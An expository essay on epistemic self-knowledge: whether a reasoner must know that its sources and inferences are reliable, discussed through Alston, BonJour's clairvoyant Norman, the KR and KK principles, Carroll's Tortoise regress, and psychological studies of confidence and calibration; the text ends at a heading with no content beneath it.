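# Can a reasoner know that its own reasoning is reliable, and does it need to?

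## Being reliable and knowing that one is reliable

Everyone relies on perception, memory, introspection and reasoning, but it is hard to say what entitles anyone to do so. This is an old problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid considered it the most basic question in the subject, and the American philosopher William Alston (1986) agreed in *Epistemic Circularity*. A version of the problem arises for any reasoner, meaning anything that draws conclusions and can also draw conclusions about itself, whether it is a person, a formal system of proof or a computer program.

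Whether a reasoner can know that its own reasoning is reliable is a different question from whether it must know this to reason and act reliably. The two are easy to confuse because the experts people most like to consult are good at something and also know that they are, but answering one question does not settle the other. Alston's *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* describes a dog that knows a walk is coming because it sees him get out the chain. The dog knows this without having a concept of evidence, let alone a view on whether chains are good evidence of walks. So a reasoner might lack knowledge of its own reliability and not need it, have the knowledge and get no use out of it, or need the knowledge and have no way to get it.

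### Terms

Alston defines a source of belief as reliable if it tends to give true beliefs in the kinds of situation in which it normally works. A source can have this tendency without having a track record. *How to Think about Reliability* (Alston 1995) points out that a thermometer fresh off the assembly line may be perfectly reliable before anyone has tested it, and an atlas may be reliable though nobody ever opens it. Counting successes is the most direct way to find out whether a source is reliable, but it doesn't make the source reliable.

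Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion, and the fault lies with the premises. So Alston, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, assesses inference conditionally, by how often it leads to true conclusions when its premises are true.

Reliability is always relative to a kind of process and a range of conditions. Telling trees apart by sight may have a quite different success rate from telling maples apart by sight at dusk, and a thermometer can be reliable even though it would fail on the sun. A process's success rate can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of weather forecasts, which deserve more trust now than they did twenty years ago.

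A reasoner is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is different from reliability. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and holds every answer with 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time. A doctor who is right 95% of the time but only 60% confident in her judgments is reliable but badly calibrated.

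A belief is justified if the person who holds it is entitled to it, but philosophers have long disputed what that entitlement requires. On one view, a person is justified if nobody could blame them for holding the belief. Alston notes that a person can be justified in this sense and still be unreliable. For example, someone may have been observing things under abnormal conditions for years, with no way of finding that out. They may be reasoning as well as anyone could ask and still be wrong most of the time.

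The last distinction is between first-order beliefs, which are about the world, and second-order beliefs, which are about one's own beliefs or how one came by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example. "There is a cat in the distance" expresses a first-order belief, and "I am severely near-sighted" supports a second-order belief about how far to trust the first-order one. Both statements could easily be true, but a person who is judging by eye and accepts the second should be less sure of the first.

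### Four combinations

If being reliable and believing oneself reliable are separate things, each should turn up without the other, and they do.

Being reliable and knowing it go together in the best tournament chess players. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* compares 3,388 tournament players' estimates of their own strength with their Elo ratings, which chess organisations compute from players' results. The top-rated players' estimates matched their ratings. The average player, however, claimed a strength 89 points above their rating, which amounts to expecting to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one, and the lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most. This overconfidence persisted even though the players had public ratings and, on average, almost nineteen years of tournament experience.

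A reasoner can be confident without being reliable, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found in his own case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how, as a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman was struck that the statistics did not weaken the feeling, and he coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for it.

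A thermometer can be reliable without being aware of it, since it has no beliefs about anything. A person can also be reliable without knowing it. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts how Pöppel, Held and Frost discovered blindsight in patients who were blind in part of the visual field after brain damage. The patients insisted that they saw nothing there, but when asked to guess where a stimulus was and point to it, they pointed to the right place. As far as they could tell, they were guessing, and they would have needed the experimenters' records to learn that their answers were reliable.

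Chess intuition is a less clear example. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 players, from candidate masters up to the world elite, a series of positions and asked who stood better. The players saw each position for five seconds, which left little time to calculate. Measured against a strong chess program's evaluations, the better players judged more accurately, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Psychologists commonly treat being unaware of how one reaches a judgment as part of such intuition. Kahneman and Klein similarly describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests did, and who at first could not say how. But not knowing how one makes a judgment is different from not knowing how well one makes it, and only the second kind of ignorance matters here. A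 talented beginner may have good first impressions without yet knowing that they are good, while a grandmaster has a rating and plenty of reason to trust theirs.

Some philosophers would say that the unaware reasoner has true beliefs but no knowledge, because they accept what Stewart Cohen named the KR principle. According to this principle, a source K can yield knowledge for a person S "only if S knows K is reliable" (*Epistemic Circularity*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Even if these philosophers are right, the patients still pointed to the right place.

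A reasoner can also be reliable and full of doubt. In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty*, Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach (2024) had 77 women without eating disorders inspect six parts of their body in a mirror, name the part they had checked last, and rate how certain they were. One group then spent seven and a half minutes repeatedly checking the same body parts, while the other did the same with the parts of a toy truck. Both groups then repeated the original task. Recall did not change significantly in either group, and about 95% of answers were correct overall, but certainty dropped only among the women who had repeatedly checked their bodies. The task was so easy that a small loss of memory could have gone unnoticed, so the experiment alone would be weak evidence. But it fits a longer series of experiments. The review *Abnormalities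 of confidence in psychiatry* traces the pattern back to work by Van den Hout and Kindt, in which compulsive-style checking lowered confidence in memory without making memory worse, and reports that other researchers have replicated this several times.

Kahneman and Klein think that, for intuitive judgments, people mostly can't tell by introspection which of these situations they are in. Sound and unsound intuitions feel the same, and confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. To find out whether someone's intuitions are reliable, they advise checking whether the environment is regular enough to learn from and whether the person has had a chance to learn it.

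### What "know" and "function" might mean

So far "know that one is reliable" has been doing duty for several things.

The strictest way to know that one is reliable is to prove it. A mathematician would have to derive, from premises she already accepts, that her methods never lead to a falsehood. This is a stronger requirement than reliability in Alston's sense, which allows occasional errors. There are limits on what a reasoner can prove about its own reliability, and the best known comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic.

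A justified belief that one is reliable seems much easier to get. It requires adequate grounds, but the person need not be able to state them. Alston insists on distinguishing being justified from showing that one is justified, which people confuse because the word "justification" is used for both.

A reasoner may also have an accurate estimate of its error rate. This is more specific than a justified belief that it is reliable. Alston, making a related point, notes that someone can be justified in thinking there are a lot of dots on a surface without being able to say how many. Similarly, someone can be justified in thinking they are usually right without being able to say that they are wrong one time in twelve. An accurate estimate is less demanding in one respect, because it can be accurate without grounds. A year later, 11.3% of the overconfident chess players had reached the rating they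 had claimed, so their estimates had become accurate whether or not they had been justified.

"Function reliably" is just as loose. If it means reaching true conclusions, the thermometer example shows that it doesn't require self-knowledge. Alston compares this to a meal, which nourishes the person eating it only if it contains the right things. Cardboard won't nourish anyone, but not knowing that a meal isn't cardboard doesn't make it less nutritious.

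True conclusions do not guarantee successful action. Kahneman and Klein retell Robin Hogarth's case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. His predictions came true, but he was spreading the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients. Action also depends on how much to stake on a conclusion, which makes the error rate important. A diagnosis that is right 95% of the time is good enough for prescribing rest but may not be good enough for surgery. Somebody has to know the error rate, though it need not be the reasoner. For example, the engineer who installs a thermometer can know its margin of error.

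A reasoner might also have to stay reliable when conditions change, or when it changes itself. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters with years of sound experience who face a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters' intuitions come from other fires, and may feel no different in this one. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as one of the signs of real expertise. In such cases, it is at least plausible that a reasoner with no grasp of its own limits will sooner or later go wrong, unless someone else is watching.

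So there is no reason to expect a single answer. A reasoner might be unable to prove that it is reliable but still have an excellent estimate of its error rate, and that estimate might be all it needs to act well in familiar conditions. It is much less clear whether the estimate would be enough for a reasoner about to change how it reasons, because the estimate describes its reasoning before the change.

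### What a self-model adds

A self-model is a reasoner's own representation of how it reasons and how well. A thermometer has none, so it gives a reading whatever the conditions. A reasoner with a self-model can withhold judgment, check, ask someone else, or switch to a slower method. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can switch from a quick intuitive judgment to careful reasoning when there are cues that the judgment could be wrong. A reasoner can also use its self-model to decide where to look. Socrates was sure that he did not know what virtue was, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this gave him a motive to find out.

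People often don't check their reasoning even when they easily could, because nothing prompts them to. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of ten cents at once. It takes a few seconds to see that this would make the total $1.20 and that the ball must cost five cents. Yet Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard give the wrong answer, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

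The self-model also has to be roughly right, and in some detail. *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* reports an experiment in which people did a perceptual task with the option of checking. They also filled in a questionnaire on how much they distrusted their own minds, with items such as "my memory can mislead me at times". Ideally, people would check more when the task is hard, but those with more distrust adjusted their checking less to the difficulty of the stimulus. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance, but it makes sense, because general distrust of one's mind carries no information about which of one's judgments are bad.

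## Whether a source gives knowledge only to those who know it is reliable

According to the KR principle, a source gives someone knowledge only if they know it is reliable. By this standard, Alston's dog does not know that a walk is coming, and a two-year-old does not know that there is a cup on the table. Anyone who accepts this has to give up a lot of apparent knowledge, so the principle needs a good argument.

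### Norman the clairvoyant

The best-known argument is an invented case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Zalabardo (2006) quotes and examines it in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*. Under conditions that usually hold, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance, working as it should, leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no evidence for it. BonJour thinks that Norman does not know where the President is, because as far as Norman can tell he only has a hunch, and it is irresponsible to hold on to a hunch like that.

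BonJour chose such an outlandish case because ordinary perception makes a poor test. In Zalabardo's example, Alicia sees a train approaching the platform, and most people would say that she knows it is coming. This may not show that good eyesight is enough for knowledge, because an ordinary adult also believes that she is seeing the train and that her eyes are reliable in such cases. A supporter of the KR principle can say that these beliefs are what give her knowledge. Stipulating that Alicia lacks them may not help, because people are so used to assuming them that the assumption could still affect their verdict. BonJour's case avoids this problem because nobody makes such assumptions about clairvoyants.

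BonJour's target is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Its leading defender, Alvin Goldman, agreed that Norman's belief is unjustified but gave a different reason. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman had already argued that a reliably produced belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief had they used it as well. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he argued that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have had inexplicable beliefs before, and most of them would have checked out. Since Norman has noticed nothing of the kind, he should conclude that he has no such power. His mistake is therefore to ignore a reason for doubt. A child who trusts her eyes has ignored no such reason, so she can know that there is a cup on the table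 without thinking about her eyes at all.

This works only if Norman has grounds for the doubt. If his power has never operated before, the lack of earlier signs gives him little reason to doubt it, and Goldman might have to say that Norman knows where the President is. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) also finds several later reliabilist replies unsuccessful. It proposes instead that Norman loses his justification through a kind of higher-order defeat, in which something about how he came by the belief counts against it.

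Zalabardo questions how far we can trust the verdict on Norman. Many people are convinced that clairvoyance does not exist and that anyone can easily find this out. They are meant to suppose otherwise when they read the story, but they may still judge Norman as they would judge a real person who claimed to sense where the President is. If people's background beliefs lead them to judge Alicia favourably and Norman unfavourably, intuitions about the two cases can't settle whether reliability is enough for knowledge.

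Alston objects that demands like BonJour's rest on a confusion between two levels. Being justified in believing that the President is in New York is different from being justified in believing that one is justified in believing it, and only the second requires a view about one's sources. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* he argues that philosophers slide from one to the other. This is easy to do because anyone who asks "Am I justified in believing this?", as the dog never does, has already moved up a level and needs reasons to trust the source in order to answer.

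BonJour could reply that he hasn't confused two levels. In his view, "this came from a reliable source" is part of the reason for believing that the President is in New York, and without it Norman has no reason. The dispute is then about what it takes to have a reason, and distinguishing the two levels does not resolve it. Alston later took the middle position that a person must be able to tell what their belief rests on, but need not be able to tell that it is a good basis. The child can tell that she sees the cup, whereas Norman simply finds himself with a belief. So one can agree with BonJour about Norman and still reject the KR principle.

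### The regress

If people need evidence for everything they believe, including the reliability of their sources, it is hard to see how anyone could know anything. Zalabardo sets out the argument in three premises, using "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge:

1. A belief has warrant only if the person has adequate evidence for it.
2. Adequate evidence always consists of other warranted beliefs, which the person thinks make the first one likely.
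3. Beliefs cannot get warrant by supporting each other in a circle.

Alicia might support her belief that the train is coming with two others, that she seems to see a train and that her eyes are reliable. She might support her belief about her eyes by remembering that they have been reliable so far, but then she also needs to believe that her memory is reliable. Each line of support must go on forever, return to a belief she has already used, or stop at an unsupported belief. It can't go on forever, because Alicia has only finitely many beliefs. The third premise rules out returning to an earlier belief, and the first two rule out stopping. So Alicia does not know that the train is coming, and by the same argument nobody knows anything.

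To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject a premise. BonJour never gave up the first premise, but he has rejected two others at different times. In the 1980s he was a coherentist, and held that beliefs can support one another in a circle if the whole system is coherent enough. He later decided that some objections to coherentism were fatal, and adopted the view that some beliefs rest on evidence that is not itself a belief.

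Externalists deny that a source gives knowledge only to those who know it is reliable. They hold that whether a belief amounts to knowledge can depend on facts the person is unaware of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* lists such facts as whether a reliable process produced the belief and whether the fact itself caused it. Internalists hold that knowledge depends on the person's own states and reasons. In 1973, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used an externalist theory to answer the regress. In his view, a simple perceptual judgment is knowledge if a law-like connection guarantees that people in that state judge truly. On this view, Alicia's chain of reasons can stop at what she sees, even if she has never thought about the connection.

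BonJour thinks this answer would be unsatisfying even if externalism were true. Zalabardo replies that BonJour can't say this and also present the regress as an argument that knowledge is impossible. One false premise defeats such an argument, even if Alicia can't tell that it is false. She might also want to tell which of her sources are reliable, but that is a further request.

### Following rules blindly

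A reasoner also needs a way to get from evidence to a conclusion. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue in the journal *Mind*, showed that the same problem arises for this step.

The Tortoise offers Achilles two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, so Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, but still does not accept that Z follows from the three premises. Achilles now needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have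 reached a thousand and one steps.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles asks for but never draws the conclusion. A premise that an inference is good is just another premise to draw conclusions from, so if every inference needed one, nobody could ever infer anything. This limits what a reasoner could do with knowledge of its own reliability. If someone wanted to support a particular deduction with her knowledge that her deductions are reliable, she would have to reason that deductions of this kind are reliable, that this is one of them, and that she can therefore trust it, which is another deduction.

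In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Paul Boghossian argues that reliability alone cannot explain why deductive reasoning justifies its conclusions, for much the same reason that BonJour gives. An inference straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem never leads from truth to falsehood, but someone who made it without a proof would not be justified in believing the theorem. The reasoner's knowledge that the inference is valid cannot be the explanation either, because of Carroll's regress. Boghossian concludes that people may follow some rules blindly yet blamelessly. One is *modus ponens*, the rule for getting from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". He thinks nobody could have the thought "if p then q" without being disposed to reason this way. If so, nobody could understand "if" first and then check the rule before using it, and it would be unreasonable to blame people for not doing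 so.

But some rules that come with a concept are bad. Ethnic slurs are a common example. They may carry an inference from someone's nationality to their being cruel, and Boghossian has to set such concepts aside as defective. Timothy Williamson objects that the philosopher Vann McGee obviously understands the word "if", yet rejects *modus ponens* because of supposed counterexamples. This is a serious problem for Boghossian's account of why the rule is blameless. But it does not support the Tortoise, because McGee must also follow some rules without first certifying them.

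Other philosophers object to calling inference "blind", because they think a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. Boghossian himself defends this condition in *What Is Inference?* (2014). Without it, inference would be hard to distinguish from association. A man who thinks of rain whenever he thinks of Manchester has not inferred that it is raining there. But if "taking" is a belief that the reasoner has to apply to each case, applying it requires a further inference, which requires another such belief, and so on, as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. So defenders have to treat taking as part of making the inference, not as an extra premise. Some compare it to seeing that a conclusion follows.

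Even if they are right, this gives little support to the KR principle. Taking one's premises to support one's conclusion is a much weaker condition than knowing that one reasons reliably, since people who commit fallacies do it too.

### The problem of the criterion

The ancient Greek sceptics asked how anyone could tell good sources of belief from bad ones. To sort them, it seems, we need to know which beliefs are true, and to know that, we need to have sorted the sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic circularity states this problem of the criterion as two premises:

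1. To learn anything from a source, we must first know that it is reliable.
2. To find out that a source is reliable, we must first know that some of what it tells us is true.

If both premises are true, we can never begin to gain knowledge. Checking one source against another only postpones the difficulty, because the first premise applies to the other source too, and we have only so many sources. Alston finds that checking sense perception soon leads back to sense perception. Instead of looking out of the window for a goldfinch, one could set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. One could even use a very advanced science of ecology to work out that a goldfinch must have been there, but scientists would have had to develop that science from observations.

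The word "first" makes the first premise stronger than the KR principle as Stewart Cohen formulated it. Cohen's principle requires a person to know that the source is reliable, but not to know it beforehand.

Sceptics accept both premises. Reliabilists reject the first, and so do philosophers who think knowledge depends on evidence but do not require people to know that their evidence is a good guide. But those who reject it seem to have to allow bootstrapping, in which someone uses a source's own outputs to build up a track record in its favour.

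Coherentists agree that a source gives knowledge only to those who know it is reliable, but they deny that people must know this first. They think people come to know about the world and about the reliability of their sources at the same time, once their beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve points out that a person could reach that point by the same reasoning as someone who bootstraps, and that the reasoning is no harder when the person gains all the knowledge at the end.

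Reid rejects the second premise. He thinks we know by common sense that our faculties are reliable, without inferring it from anything. But common sense is itself a source, so given the first premise, we would have to know that it was reliable before we could learn anything from it, including that it was reliable. Reid could also drop the requirement that we know this first, and say that we know by common sense that common sense is reliable, along with everything else we know by it. He would then be in much the same position as someone who trusts a guru because the guru says he is trustworthy.

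Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in his last notebooks that trust in our sources is like the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. He thought we do not know that our sources are reliable, because trusting them is part of what makes knowledge possible. So he rejected the first premise as well, though he was not committed to bootstrapping. The difficulty is that "sense perception is reliable" looks like an ordinary statement, which could be true or false and which someone could have better or worse grounds for believing.

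All these positions have drawbacks, but accepting both premises means that nobody knows anything. Most philosophers would rather say that knowledge is too easy to get than that it is impossible.

### Awareness, reflection and default trust

Some philosophers have looked for a requirement weaker than prior knowledge that would still explain what Norman lacks. Michael Bergmann argues in *Justification without Awareness* (2006) that no awareness requirement can do this. Suppose Norman's belief has some feature that makes it likely to be true, and we require him to be aware of that feature. Either his awareness includes the thought that the feature is relevant to whether the belief is true, or it does not.

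If Norman's awareness of the feature doesn't include the thought that it makes his belief likely to be true, he might notice a tingle whenever his power is working and make nothing of it. The belief would still look like a hunch to him, so the requirement would achieve nothing. If his awareness does include that thought, he presumably needs to be justified in thinking it. Then the thought must also have a feature that makes it likely to be true, and Norman must be aware of that feature and its significance, and so on through ever more complicated thoughts.

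The main reply is that the tingle might simply strike Norman as a sign of truth. Jason Rogers and Jonathan Matheson (2011), in *Bergmann's Dilemma*, point out that something's seeming to be so is not a belief and does not itself need to be justified. This stops the regress but may undermine the original motivation, since an unreliable clairvoyant might also have tingles that strike him, in just the same way, as signs of truth.

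Ernest Sosa tries to satisfy both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief produced by a reliable process. Reflective knowledge also requires the knower to have a coherent view of their own sources on which those sources are reliable. Norman and the dog have animal knowledge at best, while Alicia may have both kinds. The KR principle is then true of reflective knowledge but not of animal knowledge, which would explain why people disagree about it.

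Cohen and Van Cleve object that reflective knowledge is as easy to get as the knowledge it was meant to improve on. A person can start with animal knowledge of particular facts, conclude from these that perception is reliable, and add this conclusion to their other beliefs. The beliefs now fit together, so the person has reflective knowledge, though the reasoning is the same bootstrapping as before. Hilary Kornblith objects in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflecting on one's beliefs is just more thinking, which a person may do badly even when it is about themselves.

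Crispin Wright accepts that we need some warrant for trusting our senses before we can learn anything from them. But he thinks this warrant does not have to be knowledge or rest on evidence. In his view, we have a default "entitlement" to take the reliability of our senses for granted. This entitlement does not come from a source whose reliability we would have to check.

Wright argues that inquiry has to take certain things for granted, and that refusing to do so would lead only to "cognitive paralysis". Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows at most that trusting our senses is practical, and gives no reason to think they are reliable. A sceptic can agree that people need to trust their senses to live their lives. Alston argued more openly that it is practically rational to trust established ways of forming beliefs, because we could not do without them and could not defend any replacements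 without circularity either. He later abandoned this argument.

Wright's theory also doesn't rule out bootstrapping. If we are entitled to trust perception, introspection and induction from the start, nothing in the theory prevents us from using them to collect evidence that perception is reliable.

### Knowing that one knows

Even if people can learn from a source without knowing that it is reliable, they might always be able to discover its reliability by reflecting on what they have learned. According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something knows that they know it. For a reliabilist, knowing that one knows involves knowing that a reliable process produced the belief. So if the KK principle were true, a reliabilist would have to accept something very like the KR principle.

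The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that internalists tend to accept the KK principle and externalists tend to reject it. If people can tell by reflection whether they have adequate reasons, they can usually tell whether they know. But if knowledge depends on the reliability of a process, finding out whether they know may take scientific research. Animals and small children seem to be counterexamples to the principle, because they know things without having the concept of knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka, who defended the principle in 1962, could set them aside because he meant it only for a demanding kind of knowledge, which requires evidence so good that no further inquiry could give the person a reason to change their mind. Many defenders now claim only that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it.

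Williamson's best-known argument tells against this weaker version too. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, works through it with a short-sighted man called Mr Magoo, who is looking at a tree 100 inches tall. His estimates can be out by an inch either way. So he can't know that the tree is not 99 inches tall, because even if he judged correctly that it was not, he could easily have made the same judgment about a 99-inch tree. The same goes for 101 inches. In general, if Magoo does know that the tree is not some number of inches tall, then it is not one inch taller than that either. Suppose he is aware of this limit on his eyesight. Then he can reason as follows:

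1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall.
4. So he can deduce, and thereby know, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.

He can repeat these steps to show that the tree is not 2 inches tall, then 3, and so on. After a hundred rounds he knows that it is not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. The other assumptions are modest: Magoo can see that the tree has some height, knows how poor his eyesight is, and can gain knowledge by deduction. So Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false.

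If he is right, the range within which Magoo can place the tree's height widens by an inch at each end with each further level of knowledge. In Williamson's simplest model, Magoo knows that the tree is between 99 and 101 inches tall, but the most he knows that he knows is that it is between 98 and 102. At the hundredth level, he lacks even the knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall. Dutant counts such results against the argument, since it is hard to see any difference between one very high level and the next.

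In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (2023), Michael Cohen (not the Cohen of the KR principle) thinks that Magoo may use his knowledge of his margin for error only once. He compares the argument to a story about two teachers. Aya tells her students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who can't reach her, tells them that if they know from Aya that there is no quiz on a given day, there will be none the day after. The students can conclude that there is no quiz on Tuesday. But they can't then rule out a quiz on Wednesday, because they know about Tuesday partly from Bob, and his rule covers only what they know from Aya.

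Magoo's margin for error similarly covers only what he knows by looking. He can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and he can deduce from the margin that it is not 1 inch tall. But because he knows the latter by deduction, not by looking, he cannot apply the margin again to rule out 2 inches. Williamson could reply that knowledge by deduction has to be safe from error too. Cohen is willing to grant that all knowledge has some margin for error, but it does not follow that the same one-inch margin applies to all of it.

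This is a good reply to the argument about the tree, but Williamson gives another argument in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that does not depend on Magoo knowing his margin.

The example is a clock face with a single hand and no markings. Someone looking at it from a distance can't tell each position of the hand from the positions right next to it, but can easily tell 3 o'clock from 9 o'clock. The KK principle implies that if the viewer can't rule out a second position, and couldn't rule out a third if the hand were at the second, then the viewer can't rule out the third either. Repeating this inference in small steps around the face leads to the false conclusion that the viewer can't tell 3 o'clock from 9 o'clock. Williamson proves that the problem persists in a wide range of more realistic models, provided that no position on the clock face is special.

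Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, gives up the KK principle but keeps the more modest principle that anyone who believes something knows that they believe it. People usually find out what they believe about the weather by thinking about the weather, and Tarnowski argues that this is not a kind of inner perception with its own margin for error. If so, a reasoner could know very well what it believes without being guaranteed to know which of its beliefs are knowledge.

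### Justification and performance

The regress arguments show that no reasoner can establish that every source and rule is reliable before using any of them. So either people can have justified beliefs without doing this, or nobody has any. But this problem arises only if the requirement covers all sources and rules at once. A hospital can insist on testing each new thermometer before nurses rely on it, because the hospital has other thermometers for comparison. Norman could likewise have checked a newspaper to see where the President was.

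A separate question is whether knowing more about one's own knowledge makes one better at getting things right. Some philosophers have suggested that when the stakes are high, people should act only on what they know that they know, or on what they know at even higher levels. Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, argues against this with an example. You count 350 people in a lecture room. Your count is exactly right, but you know that you could easily be off by up to five. So you know that there are at most 355 people, but you don't know that you know it. You then ask a trustworthy oracle whether you miscounted by between one and five, and the oracle says no. From this answer and your count, you know that there are exactly 350 people, you know that you know it, and so on for many levels. You therefore also have many levels of knowledge that there are at most 355.

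Yet if the fire-safety limit for the room is 355, you have no better reason than before to think that the room is within it, because the oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 360 people. Salow compares this to skydiving with a main parachute and a backup. A third parachute would make the jump safer, but a guardian angel who removed every pack with exactly one defective parachute would not. The angel would ensure that a jumper with two good parachutes could not easily have been in danger from a single fault, but would leave the packs in which both were defective.

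Information about how accurate one is can matter a great deal, but it is different from extra levels of knowledge. *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* discusses someone who counts 53 people in a room and may be off by a few. Suppose she concludes that a hundred handouts will be enough. She can know this even if her count is wrong, because she knows roughly how far off she is likely to be. Without that knowledge, she would not know that she had enough. She needs to know something about her own reliability because her conclusion depends on it, whether or not the KR principle is true.

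BonJour stipulates that Norman's power is working under conditions in which it is completely reliable, so the case can't show whether Norman would do better if he knew about his power. Under those conditions, a second clairvoyant who knew all about his own power would be right about the President exactly as often as Norman. The conditions usually hold, but when they fail, the second clairvoyant might notice and withhold judgment, while Norman would go on believing whatever came to him. The size of this advantage depends on how often the conditions fail and how well the second clairvoyant can detect it.

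## Testing a source by its own outputs

The most direct way to test a source is to count how often it is right, but people who test their senses this way have to use their senses to count.

### The track-record argument

Alston imagines someone who collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs and notes whether each was true. The argument goes like this:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
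2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree in front of them, and there was a tree in front of them.
3. The list continues in the same way, and 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Each entry reports a belief and then a fact. The person compiling the list can learn the beliefs by asking people, but someone has to look to learn the facts.

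An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. Alston's argument is not circular in this way, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of perception. But if someone using the argument were repeatedly asked why she accepted the premises, she would eventually have to answer that perception is reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. She assumes the conclusion "in practice" by relying on her senses, even if she has never thought about whether they are reliable. The circularity comes from humans' dependence on their senses, not from the argument's form, so a creature with another way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity.

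Alston thinks the argument can still justify its conclusion. In his view, a belief that comes from sense experience in the usual way is justified unless there are strong enough reasons against it, so the compiler does not also have to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. Her premises can therefore be justified before her conclusion is, and the inference can then justify the conclusion. If she later notices that she was relying on perception, she may lose confidence in the argument, but Alston thinks her reasons are as good as before. Anyone who thinks she must first know that perception is reliable will reject this defence.

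Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception seem to run into the same difficulty. One is that people who trust their senses make successful predictions and usually agree with other observers, but we need perception to check whether a prediction came true and to find out what other observers think. Another argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, is that without reliable senses people would have no common language, and so could not even ask whether their senses were reliable. But this assumes that people could not be born with a common language, and we know that only from observing them.

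The same defence can be given for much less respectable sources. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston concedes that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its track record can be used to show that it is. A gazer could check each belief by looking into the ball again and compile a track record just like the one for perception. Alston therefore thinks the argument is little help to someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

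This is consistent with his claim that the argument can show that perception is reliable, because someone can have a good argument without being able to tell it from a bad one. If perception is reliable and crystal-gazing is not, only the person who trusts perception has justified premises, even though neither that person nor the gazer can tell this from the lists. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) describes how Alston put more weight on this limitation in his later work.

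In 1986 Alston was more concerned that nobody can achieve "full reflective justification". To achieve it for a belief, a person would have to argue for the belief, then for every premise they had used, until no questions were left. Anyone who tried this for the reliability of perception would soon need that very claim as a premise, making the argument logically circular. Alston thinks that any belief we are justified in holding can in principle be shown to be justified, as long as we take other things for granted. He compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie it as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down that rope, and the rope that holds it, and so on.

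### Roxanne and the fuel gauge

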